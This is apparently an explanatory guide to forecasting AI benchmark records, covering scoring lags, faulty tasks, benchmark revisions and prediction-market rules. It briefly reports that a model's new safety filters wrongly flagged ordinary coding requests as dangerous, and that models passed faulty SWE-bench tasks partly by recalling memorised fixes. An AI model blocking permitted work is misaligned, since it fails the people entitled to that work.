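Suppose every score appears exactly ℓ months after the model's release, and the question closes in T months. The scores that appear between now and then belong to models released between ℓ months ago and T − ℓ months from now. That period is also T months long, so a constant lag doesn't change how many new entries to expect in the long run. When ℓ is shorter than T, the first ℓ months of the period are already over, so the forecaster can look up which models came out during that time.

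Suppose a leaderboard has a lag of one month and a question closes in three months. Companies release an average of 0.5 models a month that will set a record once they are scored. Before the forecaster looks at recent launches, the random-arrival formula gives a 22% chance of no new record entry by the close.

If no qualifying model came out last month, only launches in the next two months can produce a new entry, so the chance of no new entry rises to e^(−0.5 × 2), or 37%. If a qualifying model did come out, that chance is zero under these assumptions. The original 22% is the average over both cases, because the chance that no qualifying model comes out in a month is e^(−0.5), or 61%, and 0.61 × 0.37 = 0.22.

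A forecaster can see that a strong model has a score pending, but not whether it will set a record. If it has a 60% chance of doing so, the chance of no new entry is 0.4 × 0.37, or 15%. If it has only a 39% chance, the chance of no new entry is 22%, the same as before the forecaster checked for pending scores.

An empty waiting list reduces the chance of a new entry more when the lag is longer. If nothing is waiting and the lag is two months, the chance of no new entry in the three months is 61%. With a three-month lag it is 100%, even if a company launches a far better model tomorrow.

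Real lags vary, but only the average lag matters for future launches, provided that no lag is longer than the forecast window. Suppose half of the scores appear at once and half after two months. Over the three-month window, future launches produce an expected 0.25 × 3 entries from the fast half and 0.25 × 1 from the slow half, which makes one entry in total, the same as with a constant lag of one month. For models already waiting, however, the forecaster has to look back two months instead of one. If the evaluator skips a fifth of qualifying models, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a month.

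When a model has not yet been tested on a benchmark, its scores on other benchmarks help to estimate its chance of setting a record, but they can mislead. In December 2025, according to Aigazine, Epoch AI used its capability index to predict METR's time horizons for three recent models: 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The record at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, set by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so Opus 4.5 looked likely to fall just short. METR then estimated its time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, two hours above the record. The 95% interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, but a question about the record would have used the central estimate.

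### Why release-date charts run ahead of the leaderboard

Charts of AI progress usually place each score at the model's release date, even if the score came out weeks later. A forecaster who extrapolates from such a chart will therefore overestimate the record on a future date.

Suppose the best score by release date follows the line f(t) = a + bt, and every score appears after a lag of ℓ. On the closing date T, the newest models on the leaderboard are those released at T − ℓ, so the leaderboard shows

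f(T − ℓ) = f(T) − bℓ.

A trend line plotted by model release date is higher than the leaderboard record by the slope times the lag. If the record rises by 2 points a month and scores take 1.5 months to appear, the difference is 3 points. A line that reaches 80% on 31 December therefore implies a leaderboard record of about 77% that day, because models released at the end of December won't get their scores until the middle of February.

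The correction doesn't apply if the rules accept scores from launch posts, or if they count every model released by the closing date, even if its score is posted later. It is also unnecessary if the forecaster starts from the leaderboard's current record and takes only the slope from the chart. The current record already includes the lag, so subtracting 3 points would correct for it twice.

When a measure grows exponentially, a given lag causes the same percentage error at any level. METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, so with a lag of ℓ days, a line drawn through release dates is too high by a factor of 2^(ℓ/196). The line is 31% too high for Gemini 3 Pro's lag of 77 days and about 8% too high for METR's average lag of 23 days.

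Dating scores by model release also makes backtests look better than they should. On METR's chart, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are dated November and December 2025, but METR added them on 3 and 4 February 2026. A backtest from 31 January that uses the finished chart therefore includes two results that METR had not yet published. Epoch AI's SWE-bench upgrade in February 2026 caused a similar problem, because new tests of older models put higher scores at old release dates. A fair backtest uses the data as it stood on the forecast date.

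Epidemiologists face the same delays when they count disease cases. People who fall ill today may not enter the statistics until next week, so the counts for the latest days always look too low. Estimating the true current number from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. If health offices usually receive 60% of a day's cases within a week, and they have received 120 for a day one week ago, the estimate for that day is 120/0.6, or 200.

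The most recent part of a release-date chart is incomplete in the same way. The newest models may be missing, so progress can seem to have slowed when the evaluator just hasn't scored them yet. Unlike an epidemiologist, a benchmark forecaster usually knows what is missing, because most model launches are public, and only has to estimate the missing models' scores and delays.

A forecaster can estimate the wait for a result from past delays, but the estimate will be too optimistic if it leaves out models that have no result yet. In the table, seven of the ten models had a METR time horizon within 30 days, which suggests a 70% chance that the next one will too. But METR's log for 8 May 2026 had no result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had come out 22 days earlier. With that model included, six of 11 had a time horizon by day 22. Of the four others without one at that point, one had a result by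 day 30. Applying that one-in-four rate to all five models without a result by day 22 gives 6/11 + 5/11 × 1/4, or 66%. METR also had no result for GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns that it may skip some models entirely, so the true chance is probably lower.

### Late, missed and interrupted scores

Gemini 3 Pro's score decided the AI Digest survey's RE-Bench question for 2025, while two possibly stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, went untested. The score was 1.13, on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts, and it covered only five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 37 days before the end of the year and GPT-5.2 20 days before, so an evaluator working at METR's usual speed could have tested both.

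For a model like these, the forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that someone tests it in time and the chance that it would win. If GPT-5.2 had an 80% chance of beating Gemini 3 Pro but a 30% chance of having a published score by 31 December, it had a 24% chance of changing the answer.

On OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, the people resolving the question at first missed the top score. Epoch AI gave the final result for 2025 as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Simular (2025), a company that makes computer-use agents, had announced the higher score on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which used AI Digest's figure, resolved to 70–80% on 17 January. With the original figure, it would have resolved to 60–70%, which traders had given only a 7% chance.

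Simular's results were easy to miss because the company isn't a famous lab. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review of an AI scenario's predictions, also needed a correction after its author found a high score, dated 3 October 2025, from Simular's agent. It is worth searching for results from small companies and academic teams before concluding that a record has stood still.

o3 was a case of early news rather than late news. OpenAI announced it in December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, among people who answered before the announcement, was below the score that o3 had already reached. The survey's reference numbers changed only several weeks after it opened, and Epoch AI found that some respondents still reasoned from the old 55% on SWE-bench Verified.

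o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was still useful to forecasters, even though the organisers rejected it. It showed four months in advance that a model capable of roughly 70% was on its way. The released version scored 69.1% in April 2025, well above January's record of 64.6%. A forecaster who dismissed the December score because it didn't count would have missed the best available clue about the next record.

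A release can also be interrupted. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 but had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls, according to *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) from the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒. The model returned on 1 July, so an evaluator who hadn't finished in the first three days had to wait almost three weeks to continue. Android Bench added the model 29 days after its launch, but only seven days after its return.

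Fable 5 also came back with new safety filters, which sometimes wrongly flagged ordinary coding requests as dangerous. Scores from before and after the suspension may therefore differ even on identical tests. Some experts thought the filters had already affected the model's score on the coding leaderboard LiveBench.

### When companies choose the date

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released four of the models in the table between 18 November and 11 December 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out one day after Gemini 3 Pro. The dates alone don't show whether the companies were responding to each other or finishing their work before the holidays. But OpenAI had also announced o3 in December 2024, so a forecast for a question that closes on 31 December should assume a somewhat higher launch rate in the final weeks than the yearly average.

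When many models launch close together, they may also wait longer to be tested. METR took 25 to 77 days to add the models from that period, except for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had tested in advance. A model launched in mid-December could therefore have a record in its press release but may be added too late for a question that depends on METR.

Companies also postpone launches when a model disappoints them. 商傳媒 reported in August 2026 that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was struggling to meet internal performance targets. News like this should lower a forecast, because the model is less likely to arrive before the deadline and is probably weaker than people had assumed.

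Forecasts can be too low when forecasters expect companies to hide good scores. In the AI Digest survey, many thought that AI labs would avoid reporting high results on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the record reached 82%. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters overrated this reluctance and also ignored the existing trend. Outside evaluators can publish scores too, as the US AI Safety Institute did with o1, so a record can appear even if the developer reports nothing.

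A company may do the reverse and publish a score while holding back the model. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks it first on its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 93.9%, while the table on There's An AI For That puts Claude Opus 4.7 first with 87.6%. A forecaster who doesn't check whether a limited release counts could start 6.3 points away from the right record.

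That distinction became more important on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause, which has no fixed end date, makes a new Anthropic record less likely if the rules require a model that anyone can use, but Anthropic could still publish scores for a limited-access model, as it did with Mythos Preview.

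Suppose the pause lowers the chance of a general Anthropic launch in the next three months from 70% to 20%. In the earlier example with three companies, the chance that at least one sets a record then falls from 65% to 1 − 0.88 × 0.72 × 0.85, or 46%. The 20% is a guess, and a forecaster should change it quickly if Anthropic announces better filters. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until January. This hardly affects a three-month forecast, because a model that starts training in January is unlikely to be ready by the end of February.

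### The cut-off on 31 December 2026

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, has a contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking of AI models at the end of 2026. The contract's rules, *CODINGMODEL*, use the ranking by "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. A score that appears at 11:00 a.m. on 31 December will not count, nor will a correction that LiveBench makes that afternoon, even if it shows that another company should have been first in the morning.

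The OSWorld organisers wanted the best score anyone had achieved by the deadline, so they could add Simular's result when they learned of it. Kalshi's contract instead depends on what one web page shows at one moment, which leaves less room for argument but makes the publication lag much more important.

Suppose LiveBench takes two weeks to add a new model and the contract closes on 31 December. A model must then come out by 17 December to count, so on 30 November only the next 17 days of launches can affect the result. If companies release an average of 0.5 models a month that would take first place, the chance of no such launch is 60% over 31 days and 76% over 17. If no released model is still waiting for a score, a trader who forgot the lag would underestimate the current leader's chance of staying first by 16 percentage points.

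In August, traders and experts could see the same leaderboard, but the experts put more weight on a possible launch before the deadline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. 商傳媒 reported that traders were paying close to 60 cents for a contract worth $1 if Anthropic won. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a special coding version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not yet released, was the most likely thing to change the market.

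If two companies tie for first place, a "Yes" on either pays 50 cents. If three tie, each pays 33 cents, because Kalshi rounds down. If a company without a contract wins, all nine "Yes" contracts pay nothing. The panel put the chance of this at 9.5%, and Abacus.AI, which had no contract, had the fifth-place model with 82.47. The nine listed companies' probabilities should therefore add up to less than 100%.

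Much of the best information about timing is private, such as labs' launch plans and which models evaluators are testing. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, which offers the Kalshi contract through another platform, bars trading by people with important non-public information and by employees of the organisation that supplies the ranking. At one point its prices implied a 62% chance for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 6% for Google. If traders obey the rule, such prices won't reflect what insiders know about a launch planned for mid-December.

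Similar contracts can close at different times on the same day. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) describes a contract on Polymarket, another prediction market, that decides the best AI model of 2026 by the Chatbot Arena ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December. Its rules specify the ranking with "style control" off, which means the ranking isn't adjusted for things like the length and formatting of answers. A trader who uses one market's price as a guide to the other should check when each contract closes and which ranking it uses.

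A question can also close before it resolves. The Metaculus question *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (romeodean, 2024) asked for the best score before 2025. It closed on 31 December 2024 and resolved four weeks later. The rules determine whether a score that appears in those weeks can change the answer, so a long wait for resolution doesn't by itself give late results more time.

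A grace period changes the forecast, such as the two months allowed in the Manifold question on METR's best time horizon. Judging by the delays in the table, two months would be long enough for nine of the ten models to be counted, even if they had come out on the last day before the grace period. Gemini 3 Pro, which waited 77 days, would have missed the end of the grace period by more than two weeks.

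## What happens near the ceiling, or when the benchmark itself changes?

On most benchmarks, even a perfect model would score below 100%, because some tasks have wrong reference answers and others have tests that reject correct work. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, a perfect model would score about 95%. That score is the benchmark's ceiling, whereas an ordinary S-curve levels off at 100%. As the record score nears the ceiling, its growth has to slow, however fast models are improving.

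### An S-curve with a ceiling

Ordinary log-odds compare a score p with its distance from 100%. To allow for a ceiling c, the forecaster compares p with its distance from c instead:

L_c(p) = ln( p / (c − p) ).

The forecaster picks a value for c, extends a straight line as before, and converts the result back with

p = c / (1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose the record is 75% today and was 65% six months ago, close to the SWE-bench Verified figures in August 2025. With a ceiling of 95%, the capped log-odds rose from ln(0.65/0.30) = 0.773 to ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.322, a gain of 0.549. A four-month forecast adds two-thirds of that gain to today's value, giving 1.687, which converts to a score of 80.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other ceilings and a longer horizon.

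| Ceiling | Room above 75% | Forecast for 4 months | Forecast for 12 months | Forecast if log-odds rise by exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 points | 80.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| 95% | 20 points | 80.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 88% | 13 points | 79.4% | 84.5% | 82.7% |

Over four months, the choice of ceiling changes the forecast by only about 1 point. A lower ceiling leaves less room for improvement, but it also makes the recent rise from 65% to 75% larger in log-odds, and the two effects largely cancel. Over a year, the difference grows to about 4 points. The last column takes the pace of improvement from another source, such as a capability index. A lower ceiling then leaves less room without raising the estimated pace, so the choice of ceiling changes the forecast by more than 6 points.

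The ceiling also affects base rates. With a ceiling of 95%, a jump from 70% to 75% is a gain of 0.29 in capped log-odds. The same log-odds gain from 90% raises the record only to 91.2%. A forecaster who expects a 5-point jump from 90% because past jumps were that large will forecast too high.

A few records are not enough to estimate the ceiling c. Suppose the record stood at 55%, 65% and 73% on three evenly spaced dates. The only capped S-curve through all three points has a ceiling of 90%. If the last score had been 72%, the ceiling would be 82%, and if it had been 74%, the ceiling would be 103%, which is impossible. METR gives the same reason for not fitting S-curves to its own data, explaining that small differences in the early part of a curve lead to wildly different limits. Checking the tasks is a better way to estimate the ceiling.

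### How many SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty?

Epoch AI estimates on its SWE-bench page that 5–10% of the tasks have errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. OpenAI's audit, published on 23 February 2026, found more faulty tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A second team checked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

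In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task from the code-checking tool Pylint is to add support for Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests check for things outside the description. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven have other problems.

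The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, where faults are most likely to turn up. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%.

But models did pass some of the faulty tasks. The record was about 81% on 23 February. Fifty-two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% according to Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark results. A model with that score fails 62 tasks, so it must have passed at least 20 of the 82 faulty ones. Claude Mythos Preview, at 93.9%, must have passed at least 51. A forecaster who had treated 83.6% as a hard limit would have assigned both results zero probability.

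A model can pass a faulty test by guessing an unstated requirement, such as the function name the original programmer chose, or by reproducing the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found signs of such memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

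OpenAI looked more widely for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task when given little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers, a separate model checked that it hadn't given them away. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorisation adds to a score, so a forecaster can't subtract them.

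Whether a model remembered a fix or worked it out doesn't matter much for forecasting the record, because both count equally unless the rules exclude remembered fixes. The right ceiling for the formula is therefore the highest score a model can actually get, which may be well above the share of sound tasks. Trying several ceilings, with some weight on 100%, is safer than relying on one.

A forecast can also be accurate even when its assumed ceiling is wrong. In the August 2025 example, the twelve-month window gave 84.1% with no ceiling and 81.0% with a ceiling of 88%. The record at the end of December was 80.9%. Someone checking the forecast then would have had good reason to trust the 88% ceiling, but Mythos Preview later beat it by almost 6 points.

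The slow progress over the winter looked like a ceiling too. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which collects Anthropic's published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5 points above Opus 4.5. That was the smallest gain on the list, and even that used a modified prompt. OpenAI asked whether the models or the dataset caused the slowdown. The later scores suggest that much of it came from the models.

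### When a main source stops publishing

OpenAI announced with its audit that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it recommended that other developers do the same. So one of the few companies likely to set a record would no longer publish its scores on the benchmark.

In the earlier example with three companies, Anthropic had a 42% chance of launching a model that sets a record, OpenAI 28% and Google 15%, so the chance of at least one record was 65%. If OpenAI's models no longer get a score, that chance falls to 1 − 0.58 × 0.85, or 51%. If there is a 50% chance both that an independent evaluator tests the OpenAI model in time and that the rules accept the score, OpenAI's 28% becomes 14% and the chance of at least one record is 58%.

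A forecaster in this position should first check whether the other companies' latest launch posts still report the benchmark. Anthropic's did, and the record kept rising without OpenAI. The forecaster should then check who else runs the tests and how often. The SWE-bench team does, but Willison noted that it rarely updates its leaderboard. The forecaster should also allow for the remaining companies stopping too, which becomes more likely as scores approach the ceiling and new records attract little attention.

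Past records may also need another look, because a trend line that includes OpenAI's scores reflects more competing labs than will count toward the question being forecast. This hardly mattered on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic's models had set the recent single-attempt records.

### The correction of FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores once people had checked them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, reports that 42% of the problems had errors.

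| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems after | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the same models' scores rose across the board after the fixes, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. One would expect this if the old version had been marking correct answers as wrong.

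Such a rise can be large. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems had errors. If each error had made its problem impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 57%, and a model that scored 40% would have solved 70% of the sound problems. If it did equally well on the corrected problems, it would score about 70% on the new version. The real rise for such a model was probably smaller, because some errors may not have affected the answer. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical".

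Removing problems from Tier 4 could change the answer to a forecasting question even without a new run. The AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI tested through its own interface, had solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%. Epoch AI then removed seven, leaving 41. The system's score on the remaining problems could be anywhere from 39% (16 of 41), if it had solved all seven, to 56% (23 of 41), if it had solved none of them. The 12 corrected problems could change the score further.

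Suppose a question that opened in April 2026 asked whether any system would reach 50% on Tier 4 by 30 June. If the best score on the old version was still 48%, the answer on that version is No. The same system might score 56% on the new version, which would make the answer Yes. Epoch AI keeps the old version on a separate page, so both answers have an official source.

A forecaster facing such a question has to estimate which version the person resolving it will use. If w is the chance that the old version decides,

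P(Yes) = w × P(Yes on the old version) + (1 − w) × P(Yes on the new version).

If the old and new versions are equally likely to apply, and the chance of Yes is 30% on the old one and 85% on the new one, the forecast is 57.5%. A clear statement from the organiser would move that forecast 27.5 points up or down, so it is well worth asking. In this case, forecasters had a month to ask after the notice of 11 May.

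New versions also start without scores for some models. Epoch AI first published corrected scores for a selection of models, including recent Claude Opus models, and promised scores for Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models "shortly". The first record on the new version was therefore set with some of the strongest models missing. When their scores arrived, any rise in the record came from Epoch AI catching up on its testing.

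To use old records in a new trend line, the forecaster needs models scored on both versions. Suppose one model scores 40% on the old version and 55% on the new, a difference of 0.61 in log-odds. Adding 0.61 to an old record of 30% converts it to about 44%. Several such models are better than one, and if their differences vary widely, it is best to drop the old records. Joining the two series without conversion would make the change of version look like several months of progress.

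### Same name, different test

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified setup by replacing the scaffold, rebuilding the environments in which the code runs and changing the token limits. It then retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. The tasks were unchanged, including the faulty ones, so the ceiling stayed the same and scores moved closer to it.

Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. An older model that Epoch AI chose not to retest no longer appears, even if it once held the record. The answer to a question that depends on "the highest score on Epoch AI's chart" could therefore in principle go down.

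Not every update matters this much, and you can't tell which ones do from the version numbers alone. Epoch AI released four versions in 23 days. The February upgrade was 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.0.2 followed the next day, and 2.0.3 came out on 6 March. Epoch AI didn't expect the last three to affect existing scores.

OSWorld is harder to follow because its maintainers keep editing the tasks. No single date separates old scores from new ones, so two scores reported six months apart may come from slightly different tests. A forecaster can check for this by finding an old model that someone has recently retested with the same scaffold. If its score has risen by 3 points, the edits probably account for some of the record's recent gain.

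### A measure that ran out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon has no 100% mark, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon METR can measure well. METR fits an S-curve to a model's chance of success on tasks that take skilled people anything from seconds to many hours. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To estimate that length well, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, including tasks that the model usually fails.

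By early 2026, METR's benchmark had too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a new set of tasks in January raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving five that it never solved. The interval is wide partly because METR had only estimated, not measured, how long people need for many of the longest tasks.

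The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 196 days, that is almost two years of progress. So Opus 4.6 could have been well behind the long-run trend or far ahead of it. Despite this uncertainty, a question about the record would have resolved to the central estimate.

METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was at first about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, but METR lowered it to about 12 hours on 3 March after finding a mistake in its statistical model. If a question had asked whether any model would reach 14 hours by the end of February, the answer would have changed from Yes on the closing date to No three days later.

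In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. From then on, a forecaster could correctly predict the next model's capability and still not know what number METR would publish, or whether it would publish one. The Manifold question on the best time horizon by August 2026 allowed results until the end of October, but METR's next set of tasks did not arrive until 20 November.

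METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that the time horizon is still growing exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

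The update also includes more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The level of any future record will depend partly on how METR weights such tasks, since a set with more of them would give the same model a shorter time horizon.

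Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to a 40-hour week for Astra seven months later would mean one doubling every four months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison mixes progress with the change of test. When METR made the smaller change in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old intervals. Those 14 models allow a comparison between the old and new sets, while the other 19 have results only on the old one.

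Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 help show which parts of the measure hold up under such changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than four months of progress, as much as a typical short-range forecast covers.

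In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which is reassuring for forecasts at today's level, but it may not hold for new tasks that take weeks.

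Adding longer tasks may not work indefinitely. Cotra points out that people usually split a month of software work into parts that several of them can do at once, so a very long task may be a bundle of shorter ones. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, and a record in hours would no longer be very informative.

For now, the safest approach is to start from the latest record on the current set of tasks, apply the expected number of doublings, and make the interval wide enough to cover a revision of the level. A forecaster should switch to results on the new set of tasks as soon as they exist, rather than carry over an old record by hand.

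### What a question should specify

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to argue about afterwards. A question writer can add a clause for each kind of change, but every clause has a drawback.

| Possible change | Clause | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the tasks | Only scores on the version in use when the question opens count | Evaluators may stop running the old version, so its record freezes |
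| A new version of the tasks | The newest version on the closing date counts | A correction can decide the question without any new model |
| A new test setup | The question continues if the maintainer expects no effect on existing scores | It relies on the maintainer's judgement, which may be wrong |
| A correction to one score | The value shown at the closing time is final | It locks in mistakes, such as METR's 14.5 hours |
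| A correction to one score | Corrections count if they appear within 30 days | It delays the result, and a later correction still has no effect |
| A source stops publishing | The last accepted record stands | People who bet on no change win for reasons unrelated to AI |
| A source stops publishing | The organiser cancels the question | All the forecasts go to waste, including the good ones |
| A successor benchmark | The question moves to the benchmark that the maintainer recommends | The old threshold may be far too easy or too hard on the new tasks |
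| A measure that reaches its limit | The central estimate counts even if the evaluator calls it unreliable | The answer may depend mostly on noise |

If a question lasts a few months, it is usually best to tie it to one version of the benchmark. Few benchmarks fall out of use that quickly, and a fixed version means forecasters have to predict only how well models will do. The resolution clause should name the exact version and, for a leaderboard, the test setup. Over a year or more, a fixed version is riskier, because an old test can fall out of use long before the question closes.

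Successor clauses, which move a question to a replacement benchmark, cause the most trouble because the same score can mean something different on the new benchmark. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer memorised answers and no model that could reproduce a complete fix word for word. A question about reaching 85% on Verified could have switched to Pro, but 85% on Pro would have been much harder to reach at the time.

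SWE-Bench Pro has changed as well. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes faults it found in the software that runs the benchmark and repairs it contributed. On 22 September 2026 Scale, the company behind the benchmark, released a second version with 642 validated tasks, according to the coding-tool company Morph. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day. Morph lists it at 89.9% in a table of scores reported by developers, almost 10 points above Claude Fable 5, while Scale's own leaderboards hadn't changed since July. A forecasting question that had switched from SWE-Bench Verified to "SWE-Bench Pro" in February would by then have needed another clause specifying which scores counted.

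Question writers can also get some warning that a benchmark may change. In the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, in which Epoch AI labels benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. It labeled SWE-bench Verified as flawed. Benchmarks with this label are more likely to be corrected or lose their sources before a question closes, so questions about them have the greatest need for the version and retirement clauses.

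## How are the pieces combined into one probability forecast?

A trend line gives a single predicted record for the closing date, and a base rate gives the chance that the record doesn't change. A forecaster can get a full distribution by simulating the coming months many times. Each run draws some model launches, gives each model a score, discards scores that arrive too late or break the rules, and notes the final record. The forecast probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

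The running example is a forecast, made on 31 August 2025, of the best single-attempt score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by 31 December.

### The inputs

**Starting record.** Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1.

The simulation assumes an average of three new models over four months. This matches the pace between January and August, when OpenAI and Anthropic had six main coding launches (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5). One Anthropic launch was close to certain, because the company had promised larger improvements within weeks, so the simulation always includes it. It adds an average of another 1.5 models from OpenAI and 0.5 from Anthropic. The simulation ignores smaller models, Google and outside teams, so the count is probably a little low.

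In early 2025 a trader in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* wondered whether 3% or 7% of the tasks were faulty. The middle of that range is 5%, which gives a ceiling of 95% on the score. Epoch AI later found that at least one model in its runs had solved 87% of the tasks, but the forecast can't use that finding because it came out after the forecast date.

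The **gain per model** is how far a new model's score is above or below the record at the start of the four months, measured in log-odds with the 95% ceiling. Five of the six launches have a clear score. The scores for OpenAI's models come from *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model | Score | Best score at the start of its four months | Gain in capped log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
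| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 62.2% | −0.34 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 62.2% | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 69.1% | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 69.1% | +0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 69.1% | +0.33 |

The simulation draws each gain from a bell curve with an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.29. An average gain raises a score of 74.5% by 2.6 points, to 77.1%. That fits Anthropic's promise fairly well, since InfoQ's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 Improves Refactoring and Safety* (2025) put Opus 4.1 only 2 points above Opus 4.

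A score counts only if it covers all 500 tasks. Anthropic's scores always count, but OpenAI's launch posts left out 23 tasks. For an OpenAI model to count, OpenAI would have to start running the full set, or somebody else would have to run it in time. The simulation assumes a 60% chance of this, which is a guess.

**Publication lag.** Developers nearly always publish on launch day. One score in ten arrives a month late, again a guess.

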